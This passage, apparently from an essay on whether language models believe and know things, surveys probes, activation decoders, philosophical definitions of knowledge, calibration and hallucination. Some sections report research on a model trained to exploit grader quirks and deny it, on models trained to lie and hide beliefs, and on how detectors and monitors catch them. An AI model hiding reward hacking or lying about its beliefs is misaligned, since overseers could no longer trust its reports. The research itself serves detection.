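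Recognising an answer is easier than producing it. The small model in Vicidomini's experiments completed only 32% of a set of factual prompts correctly, yet a linear probe separated true from false versions of such facts with a score of 0.854. Gekhman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using both of their scores to rank the same list of answers. However, their probe was trained on labelled examples, so it may have learned signs of a plausible answer that the model itself does not use.

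The model may not believe these facts. If it fails to produce a fact in 1,000 attempts at a question, that fact is not guiding its answers to that question. A probe that detects the fact has found latent knowledge, which counts as a belief only if it affects the model's behaviour elsewhere.

### Putting activations into words

A probe tests for one thing, chosen in advance. An activation-to-text decoder is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. In *LatentQA* (2024), Alexander Pan and colleagues trained one on examples with known answers. For example, if a model is instructed to talk like a pirate, the decoder receives the activations but not the instructions, and learns to answer questions about how the model will talk. Adam Karvonen and colleagues extended the approach in *Activation Oracles* (2026), training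 decoders on a wider range of questions.

The decoder is itself a language model, so it can produce a convincing answer without taking much information from the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues found that methods could do well on existing tests without access to the other model's activations, and that the descriptions often reflected information held in the decoder rather than in the other model. A fair test therefore needs a comparison with a model that is given only the text.

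Dietz, Wale and colleagues made such a comparison with a related method in *Split Personality Training* (2026). They attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the model being studied. The adapter is off while the model writes its response. Engineers then switch it on, and the model reviews the response with access to its internal states.

They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up quirks in the system that grades its responses, and never to admit doing so. For example, the grader supposedly preferred responses that mention countries' populations in brackets. Because the quirks were fictional, a reviewer could not know that a response that exploited them was suspicious. The table gives the results.

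| Reviewer | Flagged responses that exploited a quirk | Cleared normal responses |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which saw only the text | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The trained model, with the best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The comparison with ordinary Llama shows that the adapter used information beyond the visible text, but not that it identified the cause of the response from the activations that produced it. The quirks were also stored in the model's weights, so the adapter could have checked the response against them when it processed the text again. The best version of the adapter also changed how the model processed the conversation during the review. When Dietz and colleagues restricted the adapter to the original activations, the average of the two rates fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%.

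An error rate of about 5% can still be too high for monitoring. If 100 responses out of 10,000 exploited a quirk, the best adapter would flag about 97 of them and about 465 of the 9,900 normal ones, so more than four in five flagged responses would be false alarms.

### Logging a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes a more ambitious goal: a thought logging system that would keep a running list of another system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. In his example, the log for a chess program would record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with confidence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. An extended version would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, as Doyle's truth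 maintenance system does for the conclusions of a rule-based program.

The log has to contain whole propositions and the system's attitude to each, because concepts alone can mislead. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. It also matters a great deal whether the system believes that a war has broken out or wants one to. Sparse autoencoders can produce long lists of active concepts, but they don't generally show how the concepts combine. Probes can read propositions, but usually only those they were trained to read, and they apply more naturally to beliefs than to goals.

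Chalmers expects the work to take decades. A complete log is impossible, since a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, so he suggests recording only the active or most significant attitudes. To avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds, he also defines generalised attitudes that do not require a mind, so that even a thermostat counts as having a goal.

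A more basic objection is that there may be no single correct log. The short conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* takes this argument from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. Interpretationists hold that the correct attitudes are those that best explain the system, but several incompatible sets of attitudes may explain it equally well.

Suppose one log records that the chess program wants to win and believes that moving the queen will win, while another records that it wants to lose and believes that the move will lose. Both explain the move. An interpreter can reject the second log because it makes the program wrong about chess nearly all the time, but this relies on a rule that interpretations should make a system's beliefs mostly true. The objection is that even with all such rules, more than one log may remain, and the choice between them would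 then depend on the interpreter.

Davidson thought indeterminacy was fairly harmless and compared it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. If two logs differed only in that way, an engineer could use either. The objection is more serious if one log attributes a dangerous goal and the other does not. Chalmers has a partial answer, because his logger can use everything about a system's computations as well as its behaviour. A representationalist would add that the internal causes settle which attitudes the system has. According to the abstract, the argument applies only within interpretationism, so someone who rejects that theory can also reject the conclusion.

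### Telling a belief from a correlate

A probe shows that activations carry some information, but not that the model uses it. Chalmers points out that interventions can provide evidence of use, as they did for the Othello model. When researchers changed its activations to represent a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the model chose moves that suited a white piece there. If the probe had found only a correlate, the moves should not have changed in that way.

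This test is harder to apply to truth than it sounds. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the direction that best detects a property with the direction that best changes a model's behaviour, keeping the side effects on unrelated text equal. It tested truthfulness and positive sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the direction that best detected the property was not the best one for changing behaviour.

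A good probe corrects for irrelevant variation. Someone who weighs a cat in its carrier gets a more accurate figure by subtracting the carrier's weight, but making the carrier lighter does not make the cat heavier. A probe may likewise use activations unrelated to truth because they help cancel noise. So if pushing the activations along the probe's direction has little effect, the model may still use a representation of truth that lies in a slightly different direction.

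A reading of a model's beliefs should also follow the model's own view when that view differs from the truth, from the opinions of people in the prompt or from what a human observer would conclude. False beliefs are especially useful for testing this, because a probe should classify them as true only if it tracks what the model believes rather than what is actually true. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, truth probes passed this test for most of the implanted falsehoods. The evidence would be stronger if changing the same activations also changed the model's answers, advice and plans together.

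When a model lies, its output differs from its belief, but a false statement is a lie only if the model believes the opposite. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute studied seven existing groups of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it or just learned to produce the words. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appeared in the chain of thought and carried over to new tasks. One of them believed that the user was a woman and denied it when asked, but used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French.

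Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85, and tended to do better on more capable models. On models trained to lie, the same detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The best was a probe that read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the model had lied. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors may still help in an audit alongside other tools, but cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

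Another language model that read the chain of thought did much better, scoring 0.82. The comparison favours it, because the researchers had selected models whose chain of thought showed what they believed. This selection is hard to avoid, since anyone who builds a test for lie detectors must first show what the model believes, which already requires a way to detect its lies. Reading the chain of thought would not catch a model that kept its real view out of it, and the test could not have included such a model.

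## When a true answer counts as knowledge

Even if a language model can have beliefs, a true one, such as that platypuses are mammals, may not count as knowledge. Most philosophers require something more, because a lucky guess can also be true. Fierro and colleagues turned several definitions of knowledge into tests for language models, using the platypus as their example. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, passed some of the tests and failed another.

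### Believing what follows

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell defended the view that knowledge is simply true belief. He excluded lucky guesses by asking more of belief: nobody can believe a proposition in isolation, without holding related beliefs. Fierro and colleagues made this precise. A model believes a proposition p in the required sense only if:

- it has high confidence in p, compared with the alternatives;
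- it also believes every proposition that follows from p;
- it believes nothing that implies that p is false.

Llama 3 answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. Fierro and colleagues concluded that, by this definition, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals.

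That conclusion depends on how one reads "mammals do not lay eggs". The sentence contradicts Llama 3's other answers if it is about all mammals, but not if it is a generalization that allows exceptions, like "birds fly". Asking whether any mammals lay eggs would have shown which reading fits the model better.

No person could meet the requirement to believe everything that follows from p, which is also known as the problem of logical omniscience. Philosophers usually use "closure under implication" for the weaker claim that a person who knows p and competently deduces q from it thereby comes to know q. Even this is disputed. In an example from Fred Dretske, a visitor to a zoo sees a zebra and knows that it is one. It follows that the animal is not a mule painted with stripes, but Dretske denied that she knows this, since she has done nothing to rule out a painted mule.

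Fierro and colleagues also tested a looser definition, which counts a belief as knowledge if its relevant consequences are probably true. Llama 3 met this definition because almost no mammals lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues credit the definition to J. L. Austin, although his essay "Other Minds" is better known for comparing "I know" to a promise.

### Having reasons

For justified true belief, Fierro and colleagues required either correct reasoning or training text that plainly states the fact. When asked to explain step by step, Llama 3 listed features of mammals, such as fur and milk, and matched them to the platypus. Its explanation also included the fact that platypuses, unlike most mammals, lay eggs. The reasoning was correct, so the model met the requirement.

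| Definition of knowledge | What the test required | Llama 3 on platypuses |
|---|---|---|
| True belief that fits with other beliefs | No conflict with anything else it believes | Failed |
| True belief with probably true consequences | Relevant consequences true most of the time | Passed |
| Justified true belief | A correct explanation | Passed |
| True belief from intellectual virtue | Evidence that the answer came from aiming at truth | Not tested |

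The model gave this explanation in reply to a separate prompt, so it shows that the model could produce good reasons, but not that it based its first answer on them. Ingrid, who trusted a black cat, could also have listed the evidence she had ignored.

Fierro and colleagues discuss a fifth definition, from Timothy Williamson, but advise against using it. On their interpretation, a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", which at the extreme means whatever it outputs. Williamson's own view is quite different. He holds that nobody can know something false, although he denies that knowledge can be broken down into belief plus other conditions.

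### Which process has to be reliable

A reliabilist would ask how often the process that produced the answer gets things right. *Beyond transparency* (2025), a defence of reliabilism about algorithms, counts an algorithm as reliable if it has a propensity to give true outputs in most cases. The paper holds that a good track record is not enough. A model that has answered only three questions, all correctly, may have been lucky.

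Measuring the reliability of a process requires a description of it, and every process fits many descriptions. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of someone who sees a maple tree through a window. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and judging that a maple is near from the look of its leaves is more reliable still. But the person is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window, and that is generally unreliable. The generality problem is to find a principled way of choosing which description to use when measuring reliability.

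Suppose a model correctly answers 92% of questions about animals, but only 60% of questions about animals that are exceptions in their group. If justification requires 80% reliability, its true answer about the platypus is justified if we describe the process as answering questions about animals, but not if we describe it as answering questions about exceptions. If we narrow the description to this exact question, and the model chooses its words without randomness, the process is 100% reliable because it gives the same true answer every time. But then every true answer would be justified, including lucky guesses.

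The problem is worse for language models than for people because engineers keep changing the process that produces the answers. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) lists pre-training, human feedback, retrieved documents, tools and prompts among the things a description of that process might include. An assistant that checks official records before answering may be much more reliable than the same weights without them. The paper requires the description to be settled in advance, so that no one can choose one to suit the verdict they want, but this can still leave several reasonable descriptions.

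In *Algorithm and Parameters* (2019), Jack Lyons proposed identifying a process by its algorithm, the detailed procedure that turns inputs into outputs, together with the psychological variables that affect how it runs. This is hard to apply to a language model. If the algorithm is the whole network, the same process writes poems and answers questions about platypuses. If it is a smaller mechanism inside the network, someone has to find it first, and for most answers nobody has.

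### A Gettier case for a machine

Even a reliable process and good reasons do not guarantee knowledge. Suppose Lena asks an assistant when a museum opens on Mondays. The assistant finds the museum's official website, which has been accurate for years, reads the opening time correctly and answers "10 o'clock". But the museum switched to 9 o'clock in January and nobody updated the website. The answer is correct only by luck, because the museum went back to 10 last week when it was short of staff.

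The answer is true, and we are assuming that the assistant believes it. The assistant can cite a good source, and consulting official websites is usually reliable. But the answer is right only because the museum happened to return to its old hours, much as someone can read the right time from a stopped clock. Most philosophers would deny that the assistant knows when the museum opens.

A similar case can arise without a search tool. An engineer testing ROME edits a model's weights so that it gives Lyon as the location of a company's head office, which she believes is false. She doesn't know that the company moved there that morning, so the model's answer is now true. Recalling an answer from the weights is usually reliable, but recalling something that an engineer inserted as a falsehood is very unreliable, and both descriptions fit what the model did. Whether this is a Gettier case or just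 an unjustified belief depends on which description we should use to judge reliability, which is the generality problem.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares a real case to Gettier's. A model recommended vectorising a program called jacobi-2d, so that the processor would handle several numbers at once. This made the program faster, but not for the reason the model gave, which was that there would be fewer slow memory accesses. The paper calls this luck, but a wrong explanation doesn't show that the recommendation was lucky. The model may have been responding reliably to features of the code that it could not describe, as chicken-sexers do with chicks. The comparison with Gettier holds only if the recommendation was based on the false explanation.

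### Beliefs that could easily have been false

The assistant's answer about the museum could easily have been wrong. If the museum had had enough staff, it would have opened at 9 and the assistant would still have answered "10 o'clock". To exclude such cases, Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard, among others, have proposed that knowledge requires safety. A belief is safe if, in nearly all situations close to the actual one, a belief formed in the same way would be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a matter of local reliability, which concerns situations linked to the case in question, rather than global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process.

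Safety differs from the tracking theory of Robert Nozick, whom Fierro and colleagues mistakenly credit with the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Nozick's theory requires that someone would not hold a belief if it were false, which is the test the job applicant Smith failed, and that she would still hold it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. A model with no web access might answer "Vienna" when asked for the capital of Austria. If Vienna had never been the capital, the training text would have been different and so would the answer. If the government had moved to Graz last week, the model would still answer "Vienna". To apply Nozick's theory, we have to decide which of these situations is closer to ours. We can judge the belief safe without deciding that, because Austria could not easily have moved its capital last week. But if a company changes executives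 often, a model with fixed weights cannot safely believe that a certain person runs it, even when its answer is correct.

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten attempts, but when they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly in eight attempts out of ten. The original answer looked secure but was not. Because the physical fact could not easily have been different, the safety test can detect this only if it includes other beliefs that the same method would produce. The same applies to arithmetic. It could never have been false that 17 × 24 = 408, but someone who guesses 408 doesn't know it, because the same guessing could easily have produced 418.

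*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) applies the safety condition to machine learning and argues that reliable models can still fail to provide knowledge. It compares their outputs with beliefs that rest on statistics alone. For example, someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery has overwhelming evidence that it will lose, but most people would not say she knows this before the draw.

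Researchers can partly test whether a model's answers are safe by rewording questions and adding irrelevant details. They still have to decide which changes are small enough to count and which answers come from the same method, so safety has its own generality problem.

### Success through ability

Virtue epistemologists explain knowledge through the abilities or character of the knower. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shot skilfully, and apt if it hits the target because of her skill. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief. The museum assistant searched competently and was right, but its competence does not explain why it was right.

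Linda Zagzebski also requires that the knower be motivated by a desire for the truth and succeed because of acting as a virtuous person would. In her example of luck, a judge follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man because someone fabricated the evidence. Someone then secretly swaps that man with the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person, but not because of his good judgement.

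A language model could meet Sosa's condition with only a stable ability to answer certain questions. Zagzebski's condition is much harder to meet, and Fierro and colleagues made it harder still by requiring that only truthfulness motivate the belief. Post-training rewards answers that people prefer, and people sometimes prefer agreement to truth, so a model might have given the correct answer about Vienna partly because the user had guessed it.

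Fierro and colleagues suggest looking for evidence of virtue by tracing an answer to its training text and using a probe to check whether the model distinguishes reliable text from unreliable text. They also cite researchers who separated recall from guessing by excluding facts that a model could predict even without a critical part of the question. BERT might have failed such a test on the composer Conti if it chose Florence mainly because his name sounds Italian.

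### What philosophers and computer scientists say

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The table gives some of the results.

| Question or statement | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they have it in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |
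| Knowledge is justified true belief | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge comes from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |

The professions disagree more about models than about these two definitions. They divided more sharply over whether true belief alone is enough for knowledge, with 52% of computer scientists agreeing and 49% of philosophers disagreeing. This may explain some of the gap over models, since a model that merely gets facts right already meets this weaker standard. Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things.

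The percentages come from about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so the computer scientists' 34% and 31% differ by about one person. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and their own contacts, so neither group is a representative sample of its profession. Respondents saw informal versions of the definitions. The definition of true belief did not mention that believers must accept everything that follows from their beliefs, so the answers do not show what respondents would think of the strict test that Llama 3 failed. The survey dates from 2024, before the most capable current models.

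### Instrumental knowledge

Yildirim, a cognitive scientist, and Paul, a philosopher, propose that models have a different kind of knowledge, called instrumental knowledge. A system has it if it responds successfully to a wide enough range of prompts, with answers that are often relevant and approximately true. They contrast this with worldly knowledge, which uses a world model, an internal representation that preserves the causal structure of real things. A person can work out that a box will slip off a ball by imagining how the objects would move. GPT-4 may only have compared how plausible the two phrases were, which would explain why its answer changed with the wording.

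Their case for crediting models with some worldly knowledge as well has four steps:

1. Success across a wide range of tasks is a kind of knowledge.
2. Language models succeed by inferring the structure of a task, for example that "TL;DR" calls for a summary, and using it to predict the next word.
3. Predicting text well requires compressing it, and compression may recover the processes that produced the text, including facts about the physical world.
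4. So instrumental knowledge may include some worldly knowledge.

One objection to the first step is that it merely relabels an ability as knowledge. Instrumental knowledge requires neither belief nor reasons, and it allows for luck in a particular case, so the museum assistant could have plenty of it. Instrumental knowledge is closer to knowing how to answer questions than to knowing that the museum opens at 10.

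The third step is the weakest, and Yildirim and Paul call it a leap of faith. Their best evidence is the model that represented an Othello board after training only on lists of moves. But that took over a million training examples for one small game, whose squares and pieces are easy to list. For ordinary language they cite a study of colour words, in which the correlation between models' representations and human colour perception was only about 0.2. They expect larger models to do better, but think that in most realistic settings models will acquire only partial worldly knowledge. Partial knowledge is often enough, since many tasks don't need an accurate simulation of the world.

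Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the whole approach. They point out that psychologists normally use "instrumental knowledge" for what a person or animal learns about the effects of its own actions. They argue that a model is a tool like a map or an abacus, and that a map does not know the way home. They also deny that prediction can ever amount to understanding causes. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red light on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing it.

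The comparison with a map has two weaknesses. Being useful to someone else does not rule out knowledge, since a hired guide is useful to others and still knows the way. A map also cannot work out an answer to a new question. The traffic light example shows that prediction can succeed without causal understanding, but not that training on prediction can never produce such understanding. Text contains many reports of people changing something and seeing what happens, and a coding assistant can edit a program, run it and use the result. Whether this makes the assistant an agent is a further question, and Goddu and colleagues would say it does not.

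Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, accept that models have impressive abilities but consider it a category mistake to call them knowledge in the traditional sense. They argue that belief is a mental state and machines have none. This contradicts the assumption that models can believe, and an interpretationist or dispositionalist about belief would ask them for more support. They also acknowledge that reliabilism could allow machines to know things but do not examine that possibility.

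### Whether the answers mean anything

A more radical objection is that language models' outputs are meaningless. If the string "Platypuses are mammals" means nothing when a model produces it, it expresses no proposition, so there is no true answer to assess. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

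They support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Most people would judge that she said something false, even though everyone around her would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. So her intention must help determine what she said. The argument extends to unambiguous words because any string of letters could have a different meaning in another language, and something has to connect the speaker to one set of conventions. The intention can be implicit. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal that explains her choice of word.

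Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by arguing that a model has nothing that could play the role of Sita's concept. Tokens often do not match units of meaning, and training rewards only the prediction of tokens. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its vectors as being about words. They add that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment, but this is true only before the first layer. After attention, the vector for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that these later vectors are open to many interpretations too.

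Some philosophers reply that meaning comes from outside the speaker. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model also gets its words from people who use them to refer to things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires the speaker to intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any intention required is so slight that a model might have it.

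Others hold that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning. On this view, a model means "and" by "and" if it moves from "A and B" to "A", and from "A" and "B" to "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without expressing anything. The pattern amounts to the concept "and" only if A and B already stand for propositions.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, even though the machine intends nothing, because the machine preserves the meaning of Carson's text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this for photocopies but not for models. They argue that a model is not sensitive to meaning, because it would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs if English words had quite different meanings but appeared in the same patterns. But a photocopier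 isn't sensitive to meaning either, since it would print the same page whatever the words meant. The relevant difference must be that a model, unlike a photocopier, often produces sentences that nobody has written before.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's output seems meaningful because readers supply the meaning. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand shaped like an English sentence, a passer-by would read it as one while knowing that the ant had said nothing. They call this ersatz meaning and accept that people can learn from it. On their view, a reader may come to know from a model's output that platypuses are mammals, even though the model has not told her so.

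## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

A language model that knows platypuses are mammals may be unable to tell that answer apart from its wrong answers. The logician Jaakko Hintikka defended the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Reliabilists generally reject this principle, since on their view a reliable chicken-sexer who has never checked her results can know that a chick is male without knowing that she knows it.

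People can be unaware of their own ignorance. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia doesn't realise that she doesn't know the capital. But most people recognise at once that they don't know a stranger's birthday. A model with the same ability would abstain, or decline to answer, when it didn't know something. Abstaining alone is weak evidence of this ability, since a program that always outputs "I don't know" never states a falsehood but does so without distinguishing the questions it could have answered from those it couldn't.

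### Computing a calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the size of each group. Here is the calculation for an imaginary model that answers 100 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
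|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 72% | 18 points | 9 points |

The calibration error is 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 percentage points. The model is slightly underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the others, and these errors don't cancel out because every gap counts as positive.

A low calibration error does not show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This model got 65 answers right. If it had stated 65% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used the figure to decide which answers to check. Kalai and Vempala (2023) make the same point in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* with a weather forecaster who announces the year's average chance of rain every day. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC,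 which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC ignores calibration, since halving every stated confidence would leave it unchanged.

### Asking a model whether it knows

Early language models were poorly calibrated. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 and found that the probabilities the models gave to their answers were a poor guide to whether the answers were right.

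Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had more success with larger models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their first measure, P(True), tests whether a model can recognise a right answer once it has one. The model answers a question, and the researchers then ask it whether that answer is true and record the probability it gives to "True". Their second measure, P(IK), short for "I know", tests whether the model can tell beforehand that it will find a right answer. The researchers train a small addition to the network to predict from the question alone how often the model will answer correctly. If 12 of 30 sampled answers are right, the ideal P(IK) is 0.4.

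In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", the largest model, with 52 billion weights, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Its estimate of P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct, became more accurate when it first saw several of its own answers to the question. The model was also trained to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer. On subjects outside that training, P(IK) was still somewhat informative but poorly calibrated.

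Post-training can damage calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a calibration error of 0.007 on a multiple-choice test before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. When models state their confidence as a number, it is often much too high. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Long Phan and colleagues (2025), reports calibration errors above 70 percentage points on very hard questions. Part of this error comes from how they selected the questions. They kept only those that leading models had answered incorrectly, and even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong.

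### Wrong answers and refusals

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model guesses or abstains when it doesn't know the answer. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

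In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models' scores imply the rates in this table.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions it did not get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
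| xAI's Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly and almost never abstained. Claude Opus 4.5 answered the fewest correctly, but abstained on about half of the questions it could not answer correctly. Each model ran with its default settings, so this is only a rough comparison.

The blog Live in the Future reports newer figures from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis that uses the measure in the last column: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 86% of the remaining 43%, or 37% of the whole test. The blog divides 86 by 57 to get 1.5 wrong answers for every right one, but the correct ratio is about 0.65 (37 divided by 57). All of these models now have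 successors, which may do better.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A model that is guessing will often give different answers to the same question, so researchers can look for uncertainty by asking several times. Differences in wording get in the way, because "Florence" and "He was born in Florence" are the same answer. Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. A language model judges whether two answers imply each other, and if they do, they go in the same group. The measure is then

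H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. H is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups. The table shows two possible sets of ten answers to a question about where the composer Conti was born.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy of the wordings | Entropy of the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Florence" (3), "He was born in Florence" (3), "Florence, Italy" (2), "Rome" (1), "Naples" (1) | 2.17 bits | 0.92 bits |
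| "Florence" (3), "Rome" (3), "Naples" (2), "Milan" (1), "Bologna" (1) | 2.17 bits | 2.17 bits |

In the first set, eight answers name Florence, so the groups have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In the second, each wording has a different meaning, so grouping changes nothing. Only the entropy of the meanings shows that the second model is much less certain.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for P(True). Semantic entropy requires many runs per question, and it misses any error that a model repeats. If all ten answers wrongly name Rome, the entropy is zero. Xu and colleagues found that models can also change consistent answers under peer pressure.

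### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers can see some of the mechanism behind abstention in a model's activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to split Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations into readable parts, called features. They found that one group of features, active by default, leads the model to decline a question, and that features that respond to familiar names suppress this group.

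When the researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, the known-name features suppressed the refusal and the model answered "basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, the refusal features stayed active and the model declined to answer. The researchers then artificially activated the known-name features while the model processed the Batkin question, and it answered that he plays chess.

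The same thing can happen without any interference. In another prompt, the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers. The features therefore seem to track whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about that person. This mechanism would fail when a user asks about an obscure detail of a famous person's life.

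In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Activating the feature for unknown names made a model decline questions about people it knew, and activating the one for known names made it invent facts about people who do not exist. Both studies examined fairly small models and simple questions. The tools Lindsey and colleagues used also capture only part of what a network computes.

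Sadeghi and Becker tried a broader version of this intervention on 4,000 factual questions and three open models. For each model, they calculated a direction in its activations that separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't, and pushed the activations towards "unknown". They also had each model answer every question several times. When a model never answered a question correctly, they called the error uncertain if the same wrong answer rarely recurred, and confident if it recurred in at least four of five samples. The push raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones. Semantic entropy is also worst at detecting confident errors, which are the ones that most need to be caught.

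### Facts that appear only once

A base model would still invent facts even if its training text contained no errors. Kalai and Vempala proved this for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. Their proof uses Alan Turing's estimate that, in a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is close to the chance that the next item will be new. If 200 out of 1,000 lunch reports in the training text describe a lunch that appears nowhere else in it, then about 20% of lunch reports in new text from the same source will describe lunches the model has never seen.

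Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability also appear in natural text with that average frequency. Such a model has to give about 20% of its probability to unseen lunches. But it cannot tell which of these took place, and vastly more imaginable lunches did not take place than did. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false reports. For at least 99% of training sets, the simplest version of the result is

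hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 · (F/H) − 7/√n

M is the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once, C is the model's miscalibration, F/H is the ratio of facts to plausible falsehoods, and n is the number of documents. If M = 0.2, C = 0.02, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact and a million documents, the hallucination rate is at least 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 17%.

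The proof assumes that:

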